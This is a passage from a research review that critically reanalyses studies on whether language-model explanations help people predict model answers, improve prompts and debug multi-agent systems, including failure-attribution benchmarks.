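| Reversed assumption (France has a president instead of a king) | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced term ("a car" becomes "a sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts (the possible pet is a wild tiger) | 76% | 82% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
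| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each type had 100 questions, so the overall gain of 2 points is about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700. If explanations made no difference and people were right about 62% of the time, the standard error would be √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 700), or about 1.8 points, for each percentage and about 2.6 points for the difference between them. A gain of 2 points or more would then occur by chance about 22% of the time.

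That calculation treats the two rounds as separate samples, but people predicted the same questions in both. Whether the gain is statistically significant therefore depends on how many predictions switched between right and wrong, which Hong and Roth don't report. If 140 of the 700 switched, 77 from wrong to right and 63 from right to wrong, chance would produce a net gain that large about one time in seven. The gain would be significant only if fewer than about 50 had switched.

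The paper's abstract nevertheless states that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for model judges. The results section's description, "modest and uneven", fits the numbers better. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the study doesn't show that explanations are useless either.

Confidence changed much more. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately confident and 5 very confident, the average rose from 3.21 to 4.38, though people still got over a third of the answers wrong. The round with explanations always came second, so some of the increase may come from seeing the questions again. The study had no group that answered twice without explanations, so it can't show how much.

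Reversing an assumption is the closest of these tests to correcting a prompt, because it removes the condition the first answer depended on. People did worse than chance on these questions, both before and after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants then had to predict its answer if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. GPT-4's explanation had mentioned the differences in shape and weight, as well as the likely damage to the Oscars. The new question removes only the differences, and a reader can't tell which of these reasons would decide the new answer.

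Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a rule they could apply directly to the new question. But one participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

People also have trouble telling which steps in a chain of thought influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, changed models' reasoning to measure this influence, then asked people to identify the influential step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when participants largely agreed on an answer, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

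### Why the model judges gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two model judges, and both appeared to benefit from the explanations far more than people did. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for GPT-4.1. Taken alone, these results would suggest that explanations work well.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer yes or no every time, but the judges could decline to guess, and each refusal counted as an error. Consider GPT-4.1 reading GPT-4's chains of thought for the questions that GPT-4 had written:

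| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct, counting refusals as errors | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct when it guessed | 86.0% | 88.1% |

The reported gain is 14.9 points, but the judge's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only 2.1 points. The smaller figure understates the explanations' benefit a little, because the judge presumably declined the harder questions at first. A reasonable compromise is to count each refusal as half a correct answer, the expected score from a coin toss. Across all of GPT-4's explanations, this lowers the stronger judge's gain from about 17 points to 9 and the weaker judge's from about 30 to 15. These averages are rough because a few entries in the published results impossibly list more correct predictions than guesses.

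Even the adjusted gains are well above the 2 points for people, so scoring doesn't explain the whole difference. The judges also covered many more questions than the participants did. But on the questions they shared, the weaker judge made the same prediction as the participants only 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, when random guesses would agree 50% of the time. On questions with added facts, agreement between people and the stronger judge fell from 66% to 48% once both had the explanation, apparently because they drew different conclusions from the same text.

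A model may also predict well for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. It can answer the changed question itself and predict that another model, trained on similar text, will give the same answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* notes in its subtitle that such simulators "can bypass explanations". An explanation can also supply facts that help a judge answer the question, which would explain why one model's chain of thought helped to predict other models' answers.

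Different automatic tests can also give different results. In a later paper, Hong and Roth replaced the judge with a small model trained to imitate the target, with or without its explanations. Chains of thought helped in both tests. Quoted sentences had clearly helped the judge, but the two tests ranked the cases differently for this type of explanation. Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely model predictions match human ones.

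Model judges make much larger experiments possible. *ConSim* (2025) cites evidence that conclusions from simulated users tend to correlate with those from human studies, but adds that simulated users don't replace real people. A model judge may be adequate for ranking kinds of explanation, but it can't show how much a person will learn from an explanation and doesn't measure whether they will become overconfident.

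### What people checked in summaries and medical advice

Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but people usually correct prompts that produce longer text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* extends the approach to news summaries and medical suggestions. Nobody can predict a whole summary word for word, so the researchers checked for individual points:

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes an output and an explanation, such as that a summary should include the key event.
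2. It writes three changed inputs to which the explanation might apply, and splits the explanation into separate points.
3. Student annotators check that the explanation applies to each changed input.
4. They then check how many of its points appear in the model's new output. The share that appears is the precision.

By the students' count, precision was 81% to 89% for summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. A patient who used the model's explanation to predict its advice on a similar complaint would find only about half of the points they expected. The method may account for some of that shortfall, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of the summary explanations.

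The paper's experiment can't support its conclusion that explanations help users predict summaries better. The students checked texts they were shown and made no predictions, and there was no comparison without explanations. Most readers would already expect a news summary to include the key event, so an explanation can score highly here without adding any information. The prompt also instructed the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract.

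A larger round covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, with GPT-4 Turbo replacing the students. Precision was again higher for summaries (66% to 93%) than for medical suggestions (46% to 66%). GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other on summaries, and somewhat less well on medical suggestions. Replacing people with a model is easier to defend here because either can check whether a point appears in a text, while a test of what people learn from an explanation requires human participants.

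### Judging an answer and predicting a model

Many more studies have asked whether explanations help people decide when to accept a model's answer, which is a different task from predicting the model. A programmer checking Gemma's account of the animation script could easily do the arithmetic and see that the range is wrong, without expecting Gemma to make the same mistake whenever the parameters are named "max" and "min". If a model is nearly always right, knowing the correct answer is enough to predict its output, but people correct prompts because of the errors.

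*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025; not the team that proposed agentic interpretability) reports the largest of the recent experiments on judging. It defines an explanation as supporting detail for why an answer is correct, whether or not that detail describes how the model reached the answer. In the preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared with real models. Theta was right half the time, which the participants didn't know.

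| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. They raised overall accuracy by about 3 points, while average confidence rose from 4.7 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Links to sources raised accuracy more, and they were the only addition that made people both more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available.

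Visible contradictions in an explanation also helped people catch wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 30% of participants answered correctly, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways.

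People don't always notice errors in a model's reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed participants chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors and found that participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. Those who agreed and trusted more also detected fewer errors.

In a more recent experiment, explanations had no significant effect on reliance, confidence or trust, which seems at first to contradict the finding on reliance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI fact-checker. For each claim, participants could accept the system's verdict or call for more research, and they could open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group received reasons for the verdict, another received reasons for the system's level of certainty, and a third received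 only the verdict and a certainty score.

Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to the evidence may explain the difference. Nearly everyone opened at least some of the documents, and people reported using them more than any other information. But the results may be less different than they appear. People who received reasons for the verdict accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% in the group without explanations. That 4-point gap is close to the 4.6-point gap for Theta's wrong answers. With about 70 people in each group, the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed one this small.

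Explanations made people check less. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Some participants used the explanations to find mistakes in the system's logic, so reading less evidence wasn't always careless. In the experiment with Theta, people wanted to ask a follow-up question after about two thirds of answers without an explanation and 28% of answers with one. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

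None of these people were correcting prompts, but the same habit would cause problems there, because a developer who finds an explanation satisfying may stop testing after one successful run.

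## Whether explanations lead to better prompts in fewer attempts

Very few studies measure whether people who see explanations write better prompts or need fewer attempts to get a good one. The most direct experiment had only 20 participants, and a larger trial used a language model in place of the person revising the prompt. Neither found a benefit from the explanations that ordinary models write. One tool reduced the number of prompts people tried, but it explained what was wrong with the outputs, not why the model had produced them.

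### Labelling tweets without an answer key

In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) studied people who use a language model to label text before they have any gold labels. The researchers built a Google Sheets add-on in which the user writes a prompt in three parts: the context of the task, rules for each label and, optionally, worked examples. GPT-4o labels a sample of the data, and the user reads the results and revises the prompt.

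The 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote prompts for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale, aiming for ratings that matched their own judgement. Everyone went through at least four rounds of revision. He and colleagues randomly gave each person either 10 or 50 labelled tweets per round, with or without access to GPT-4o's explanations of its labels. GPT-4o wrote an explanation every time, and the spreadsheet hid it from half of the participants. Writing explanations might have changed the labels, but it would have done so for both groups, so it can't account for any difference between them.

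At the end, each participant labelled another 50 tweets, and the researchers scored all of that person's prompts against those labels. Average accuracy was 54.2% for the first prompt and 55.3% after four revisions, a gain of about half a tweet out of 50. Nine people improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. The mean squared error, which penalises a rating more the further it is from the participant's label, rose from 0.782 to 0.810. Participants nevertheless gave the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their prompts.

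Automatic optimisation did no better. By the fourth revision, participants had marked an average of ten tweets as good examples, and He and colleagues used these to run four of DSPy's optimisation methods. The best one reached 55.4%, and the other three scored between 52.6% and 53.6%. DSPy's documentation recommends at least 300 examples for one of these methods. Testing prompts instead of relying on explanations requires labelled examples, and ten were too few. The researchers advise users to label 50 to 100 items by hand before prompting.

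### Whether the explanations made the prompts worse

| | Explanations shown (8 people) | No explanations (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first prompt | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after four revisions | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy at end of session | 56.3% | 53.5% |
| People whose accuracy had improved by the end | 2 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| People whose mean squared error had improved by the end | 4 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

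He and colleagues report that people without explanations improved their accuracy over several revisions, while people with them did not. This accurately describes the 20 participants, but it's weak evidence that explanations do harm. Accuracy improved for 2 of the 8 people with explanations and 7 of the 12 without. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. If the true rates of improvement were 25% and 58%, a study would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mean squared error improved for a slightly larger share of the people with explanations than of those without.

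The researchers found that accuracy rose by about one percentage point per revision among people without explanations, a statistically significant trend. But they ran eight such tests, and a significant trend in one group doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

The groups compared also differed slightly from those randomly assigned. Ten people were assigned explanations, but one turned them off after the first round and another never used them, so He and colleagues moved both to the group without explanations. People who choose to ignore explanations may differ from those who read them, so it would have been safer to keep everyone in their original group. The published totals don't show whether those two people improved. If neither did, 2 of the 10 people originally assigned explanations improved, compared with 7 of the 10 assigned none, and the exact test would give a probability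 of about 7%. If both did, the counts would be 4 of 10 and 5 of 10, which is hardly a difference.

Another problem is that the group with explanations started 8 points ahead. A group that scores unusually well at first tends to score lower later, and one that scores badly has more room to improve. The two groups' scores did move towards each other, though the group with explanations still finished slightly ahead. The same pattern appears when comparing sample sizes. People who saw 50 tweets per round started at 52.0%, and 6 of 10 improved. Those who saw 10 started at 56.4%, and 3 of 10 improved.

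He and colleagues attribute the head start to chance, because participants wrote their first prompts before reading any explanations. However, participants created the answer key at the end of the session, after one group had read several rounds of GPT-4o's reasons. The explanations could therefore have caused part of the head start. If they shifted a participant's idea of what counts as "extremely negative" towards GPT-4o's, all of that participant's prompts would score higher, including the first.

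There is some evidence of such a shift. People who saw explanations labeled the final 50 tweets more similarly than people who didn't. Average agreement between pairs of participants was 0.333 with explanations and 0.193 without, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations led users to adopt the model's view when they were supposed to be teaching it their own. If so, accuracy is a poor measure of the prompt, because it can also rise when people change their labels to match the model's. Collecting people's labels before and after the session would separate the two effects.

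People given explanations also changed their labelling rules less from one round to the next, and the difference was statistically significant on one of the two similarity measures. This fits the earlier finding that people who received explanations from an AI fact-checker opened fewer of its source documents.

The kind of explanation may also matter. GPT-4o gave reasons for its labels, but a reason for calling a tweet negative can easily be about the tweet alone, without identifying which of the participant's rules led to the label, even though the rules are what the participant can edit. He and colleagues had expected explanations to be of limited use for this task because reading a short text and choosing a label usually takes less effort than reading the text and checking an explanation. Some participants still valued the explanations. One said, "The explanation from GPT gave me some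 insights to modify my rules", while others asked for shorter ones.

### A trial with a model as the prompt engineer

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* includes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 does the revising. The prompt is a set of instructions for a judge, a model that rates other models' responses, and the goal is to make the judge agree with human raters. Each run works as follows:

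1. Rate. The judge scores ten responses from 0 to 4 on one quality: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity.
2. Give feedback. Opus receives either outcome data, consisting of the ten responses with the judge's scores and the human ones, or a self-report, in which the judge describes how it makes its decisions. With the self-report, Opus also learns how many scores were right.
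3. Revise. Opus rewrites the instructions, and the process repeats for five rounds.
4. Test. The judge uses the final instructions to score 75 new responses, and the researchers compute its mean squared error against the human scores.

The researchers deliberately wrote bad starting instructions, with six criteria that conflicted in pairs, such as thoroughness and brevity. All six described a helpful response, even when the judge was supposed to rate something else, such as verbosity. Opus therefore had plenty to fix, and an accurate account of how the judge tended to rate responses could have helped.

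The trial covered 45 judges. Three were Claude models, and the other 42 were versions of three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, each tested in its original form and after each of 13 kinds of training in predicting its own behaviour. For every judge without this training, including the Claude models, outcome data led to better instructions than self-reports did. According to the researchers, these judges blamed conflicts between criteria that hadn't affected their scores, so Opus revised the wrong part of the instructions.

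Training seemed to reverse the result. In the best trained version of each of the three open models, self-reports did better than outcome data. This is weak evidence, because "best" meant the version with the largest advantage for self-reports. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, at least one of 13 versions would favour self-reports more than 99.9% of the time. The better evidence is that self-reports also did better on average across all 13 trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B. For the Llama and Qwen models, the advantage appeared only after the researchers selected the best version.

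The paper follows GPT-OSS-20B through a single set of runs on verbosity. These were its errors on the 75 new responses, where lower is better:

| Judge | Opus received self-reports | Opus received outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.813 | 0.427 |
| Trained to predict its own outputs | 0.613 | 2.800 |

The untrained judge with outcome data had the lowest error. Training the judge in order to use its self-reports would have produced less accurate ratings in this case. For the trained judge, self-reports gave a lower error than outcome data, mainly because outcome data worked so badly. Its error of 2.800 means a typical score was about 1.7 points off on a scale from 0 to 4. Opus repeatedly changed its interpretation of a high verbosity score. It did not identify that the judge was treating 4 as "most verbose" until the last round, when it told the judge to rate overall quality instead.

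With self-reports, Opus addressed the direction of the scale in the first round, because the trained judge wrote that it had been reading the scale upside down. The judge also wrongly claimed that 4 meant "very concise". Opus rejected that claim but concluded that the instructions needed to define the scale. In the next round, the judge described a shortcut of giving a 3 or 4 to any response longer than three sentences. Opus eventually told it not to give those scores unless it could find two places where the response restated the same information. The untrained judge also mentioned such rules, but in long discussions of individual examples, so Opus had more trouble turning them into edits.

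These runs don't cleanly separate explanations from results. The judge saw the human scores before writing its self-report, and often copied them into a table next to its own. Opus used them, for example, to notice that most of the human scores were 2. The copying was unreliable. The untrained judge listed the human score for response 109 as 1 in one round and 2 in the next, so some of its disadvantage may come from miscopied scores. The outcome data also included a one-sentence reason for each score, and Opus finally noticed the misreading of the scale from one of those reasons.

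A developer would normally have both the results and the self-report, but the published comparison only tests one against the other, so it can't show whether a self-report adds anything to the results. Every run lasted five rounds, so the trial measured the quality of the final prompt and not how quickly Opus reached it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* describes the effects as small and dependent on the setting, and treats self-reports as a source of hypotheses to check.

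### Explaining what is wrong with the output

The clearest reduction in attempts comes from a tool that evaluates a model's outputs rather than explaining its behaviour. *EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which users write criteria for a good output, such as language that a young child can understand. GPT-4 then compares the outputs of two prompts on each criterion and gives reasons for its ratings. Twelve people with prompting experience used the full system for one task and evaluated outputs by hand for another, with 35 minutes for each.

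| Average per person | With GPT-4's evaluations | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Outputs evaluated | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction with the final prompt, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

People tried about 41% fewer prompts and were about equally satisfied with the result. One participant learned from the system's GPT-4 feedback that the outputs were weak on simplicity, and concluded that the prompt wasn't communicating this requirement clearly. Several participants wanted the system to suggest changes to the prompt as well.

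The explanations were also only one part of the system, which scored the outputs and helped people refine their criteria. Dividing the averages in the table gives about four evaluated outputs per prompt with the system and 1.2 without it, so people may have needed fewer prompts because they tested each one more thoroughly. Every session lasted 35 minutes, so they didn't finish sooner, and some of the difference may reflect more time spent on each prompt.

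The researchers did not get an outside assessment of whether the final prompts were equally good, because participants had set their own goals. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for one. In the tweet experiment, participants were very happy with the tool, but fewer than half ended up with a more accurate prompt.

*CoPrompter* (2024) presents a similar tool, which scores how well outputs follow each instruction in the prompt and gives a reason for each score. Inspecting the scores helped participants clarify their requirements. One participant had been checking whether an article would "engage photographers from all ages and backgrounds", and changed this to whether it explained an app's relevance to older photographers and its appeal to younger ones. A better criterion makes faults easier to notice, even when the user doesn't know what caused them.

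In *iPrOp*, Li and Klinger (2024) describe a system that shows the user two prompts for classifying text, along with some of the model's predictions, its explanations of those predictions and each prompt's F1 score. The user picks the better prompt, and the system rewords it for the next round. In the published evaluation, a program took the user's place and always picked the prompt with the higher F1 score, so the explanations had no influence on the choices. Scores generally rose over 15 rounds on three emotion datasets. A user study with this system would be a good way to find out whether explanations affect people's choices, but Li and Klinger left that for later work.

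### Advice before the model answers

Prompt coaching gives advice on a prompt before the user has seen a bad output. *Is Your Prompt Detailed Enough?* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a coach for an image generator in an experiment with 132 people. More than half of the users initially believed their prompts were detailed enough. The coach got people to add more detail but did not significantly improve their experience. Added detail can help an image generator, but a longer prompt isn't necessarily a better one. The coach also couldn't explain a particular failure, because none had happened yet.

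A later version warned users about stereotypes that their prompts might reinforce and suggested other wording. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 344 people in three groups, which received this coaching, coaching on detail, or no coaching. People who received the warnings felt more capable of writing effective prompts than people in either of the other groups. Both coached groups found the experience more frustrating than the group without a coach. The tool also issued a warning about a request for "a cute toad". These results are about how people felt about prompting, and those feelings can improve even if the images stay the same.

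### Comparisons that are still missing

Several recent studies count attempts or measure effort, but they test kinds of help other than explanations. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) measures both the quality of the answer and the effort needed to get it, which both matter for this question. It compares unaided prompts, prompts improved with a checklist and prompts improved through clarifying questions, but none of these conditions includes explanations.

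People can also write more prompts for different reasons. *PatchLens* (2026) tests a tool that shows non-experts some of what happens inside a language model. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 users of Transformer Explainer, another educational tool. Writing more prompts is a sign of curiosity in a lesson, but it may mean that a developer's prompts aren't working. The number of attempts is informative only if people have the same goal and someone checks whether they reached it.

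The most important missing comparison is between reading explanations and spending the same time on extra test runs. A developer who spends ten minutes studying a model's explanations could instead sample more outputs, label more examples or try another edit. Explanations may help developers write better prompts than they would without them, but still help less than using that time for more testing.

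The closest evidence on extra testing comes from *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which evaluated a tool that helps people create test cases while they revise a prompt. People built test sets averaging 14.2 items with the tool, compared with 7.9 with a simpler version, and saved about the same number of prompt versions (4.3 and 3.9). Better tools can evidently get people to test more without more revisions, but the study didn't test explanations as an alternative.

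He and colleagues varied both whether people saw explanations and how many tweets they saw per round, so some people had explanations and 10 tweets, while others had 50 tweets and no explanations. But each combination had only five people assigned to it, far too few to compare these groups. The experiment also didn't hold time constant, since looking through 50 tweets takes longer. The *EvalLM* study fixed the time but gave the same people both explanations and automatic scoring. A third condition with the scores alone would have shown what the explanations added.

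Two other comparisons would help explain any benefit. In the first, everyone would edit the prompt themselves, but only some people would see the words that caused a fault. This is needed because language models did the rewriting in the follow-up tests of prompt-counterfactual explanations. In the second, some people would get false explanations. Claude's rewrites worked about as well when researchers had altered the answers it was supposed to learn from, and people might likewise benefit from any text that makes them reread the prompt.

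Explanations also had little chance to save time in these experiments, because a tweet takes seconds to read and GPT-4o can label 50 of them cheaply. Explanations should help more when a single run is slow or expensive, or when the output is too long for a person to check in full.

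## Whether explanations help people correct teams of agents

One run of a multi-agent system can leave a record of several thousand words, and testing a fix can require running the whole team again.

In an invented example, a running club asks a team of four agents to price 60 printed T-shirts and write to each of its 60 members with their share of the cost.

1. The planner asks the researcher for a printer's price per shirt and its delivery charge.
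2. The researcher opens a printer's website and reports $12 per shirt and $60 for delivery. The page also offers shirts at $9 on orders of 50 or more, which the researcher leaves out.
3. The planner asks the calculator what 60 shirts at those prices would cost per member.
4. The calculator returns $13, which is (60 × $12 + $60) ÷ 60.
5. The planner asks the writer to draft the email.
6. The writer produces an email that asks every member for $13.

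At the bulk price, each member would owe $10. The club sees the mistake only in the email, four steps after the researcher left out the lower price. The steps in between look fine because the calculator's arithmetic is right and the writer copied the figure correctly. The researcher didn't know the size of the order when it read the website. The planner did, but it never saw the website. Someone could read all four agents' standing instructions without finding a faulty sentence, because the problem lies in how the planner divided the work.

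### Testing a hypothesis by editing a message

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had built teams of agents. The developers read 50 to 100 or more messages per task in a plain text file. They wanted to pause a team, return it to an earlier message and try something different, but their tools didn't allow it. After changing an agent's prompt, they had to restart the task. The same error might not recur, so they needed several runs before they could trust a fix.

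The researchers built AGDebugger to meet these needs. It saves every agent's state before each new message. When the user edits an old message, the tool restores the agents to that point and runs the team again from there, keeping the original run for comparison. In the T-shirt example, a developer who suspected step 1 could add "for an order of 60" to the planner's request. If the new email asked for $10, that would support the suspicion. If the researcher agent still reported only $12, the developer might next look at how it reads web pages. The tool can't undo effects on the outside world, such as an email an agent has already sent.

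Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of five agents from Microsoft. In one, the agents exchanged 71 messages and then gave the wrong statistic for a 1977 baseball player. Six people had 15 minutes per run to look for the errors. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets for the other. On average, they read for about 10 minutes before editing anything. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one.

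Eight other people then received a list of the errors that the first group had found, and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, 5 simplified an instruction, and 5 changed the plan. Only two people got the right answer, even though all eight had the list of errors. Both had edited early messages. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it.

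The participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. The agents' replies vary from run to run, and changing a message late in a long conversation may have little effect on what follows. One person resorted to adding "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE". Others gave the web-browsing agent several tasks at once, not knowing that it could handle only one per instruction.

No participant changed an agent's standing prompt, apparently for fear of breaking something. The two successful edits therefore repaired only one run each, and a developer would still have to turn them into instructions that work on future tasks. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, but no comparison group tried to repair the runs without it.

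### Summaries of what the team did

The participants spent much of their time reading, which a summary might shorten. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes a run in three layers. The top layer lists the team's successive plans, the actions in each plan, whether each action succeeded and why the team abandoned a plan. Opening an action shows the operations the agents carried out to complete it, and opening an operation shows the original log. DiLLS gets some of this information by prompting the agents to assess their own progress, so its summaries share the weaknesses of other self-explanations.

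Twelve developers each diagnosed one failed Magentic-One run with DiLLS and another with a chronological log, and had 20 minutes for each.

| | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three people on a case reported | 20% | 58% |

The differences in failures found and in confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS was most helpful for spotting bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see in a long log. One participant noticed that the agents had counted a new plan as progress although it found only the same article as the previous one. She suggested having the agents track progress across all their plans.

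Nobody found out whether her suggestion would work, because Sheng and colleagues asked participants to propose fixes but didn't have time to let them change the agents. They also had no answer key for the failures, and relied on participants to point to evidence for each one. People using DiLLS may have agreed with each other because the tool flagged the same actions for all of them, in which case they would have agreed just as much if a flag had been wrong.

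For the T-shirt run, the top layer would probably show that the team had successfully found the price, calculated the share and written the email. A developer might still notice that the plan included no check for discounts, but the summary wouldn't draw attention to the omission.

### Faster checking without more errors caught

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people could tell when an agent's answer was wrong. Its three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser for its user and shows a trace of its steps.

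In the first study, participants had the system compare the costs of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the system had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by writing that the process looked reasonable. The process in the T-shirt run would also look reasonable, because a sensible person might well follow the same six steps.

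For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
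| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages. People caught the same number of errors with the new interface as with the ordinary trace. They made two more correct judgements with the new interface because they rejected no right answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace. The time saving is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Explanations of single answers had a similar effect on confidence in the studies described earlier.

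The researchers manually added a green tick in the interface beside each requirement that the agent reported as met, even when the report was wrong. They suspect that this contributed to the overconfidence. The list of assumptions seems more promising for a case like the T-shirts, as long as something identifies "the $12 price applies to this order" as an assumption.

### Naming the agent and the step automatically

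If people have trouble finding errors in a trace, a program could do it for them. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined that cause as the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers tried several ways of having a language model find the error. When GPT-4o read the whole trace at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average. Reading one step at a time worked better for finding the step where the error occurred, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.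 On the longest traces, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

Results have improved a good deal since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which had the highest step accuracy of the 11 methods compared. EMFA starts from the failed answer and traces its information back to the steps that supplied it. It marks where errors entered and where agents got stuck in loops, then picks up to four suspect steps. Finally, a model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. For the T-shirts, EMFA would trace the $13 in the email back through the calculation to the researcher's $12.

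| Method, without access to the right answer | Right agent: Magentic-One | Right agent: generated teams | Right step: Magentic-One | Right step: generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 53.4% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 32.8% | 26.0% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 50.0% |

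An algorithm designed the generated teams, and their runs had at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One's had up to 130. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, EMFA found the step in two more runs than the next best method. EMFA used GPT-4o and was less accurate with each of three newer open models.

A method that finds the right step only a third of the time could still be useful, because a developer can test the suggested step first. If one of 70 messages contains the decisive error, testing them in random order would take 35.5 replays on average, and starting with the suggested message would reduce that to about 24. The real saving is probably smaller, because a developer who reads the trace first would need far fewer replays with or without the suggestion.

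Higher scores on other benchmarks may not carry over to real failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted errors can be recognized without tracing their effects on later steps. For the two agent systems that record their reasoning, a simple classifier given one step at a time identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method may also score well by guessing the position where errors usually occur.

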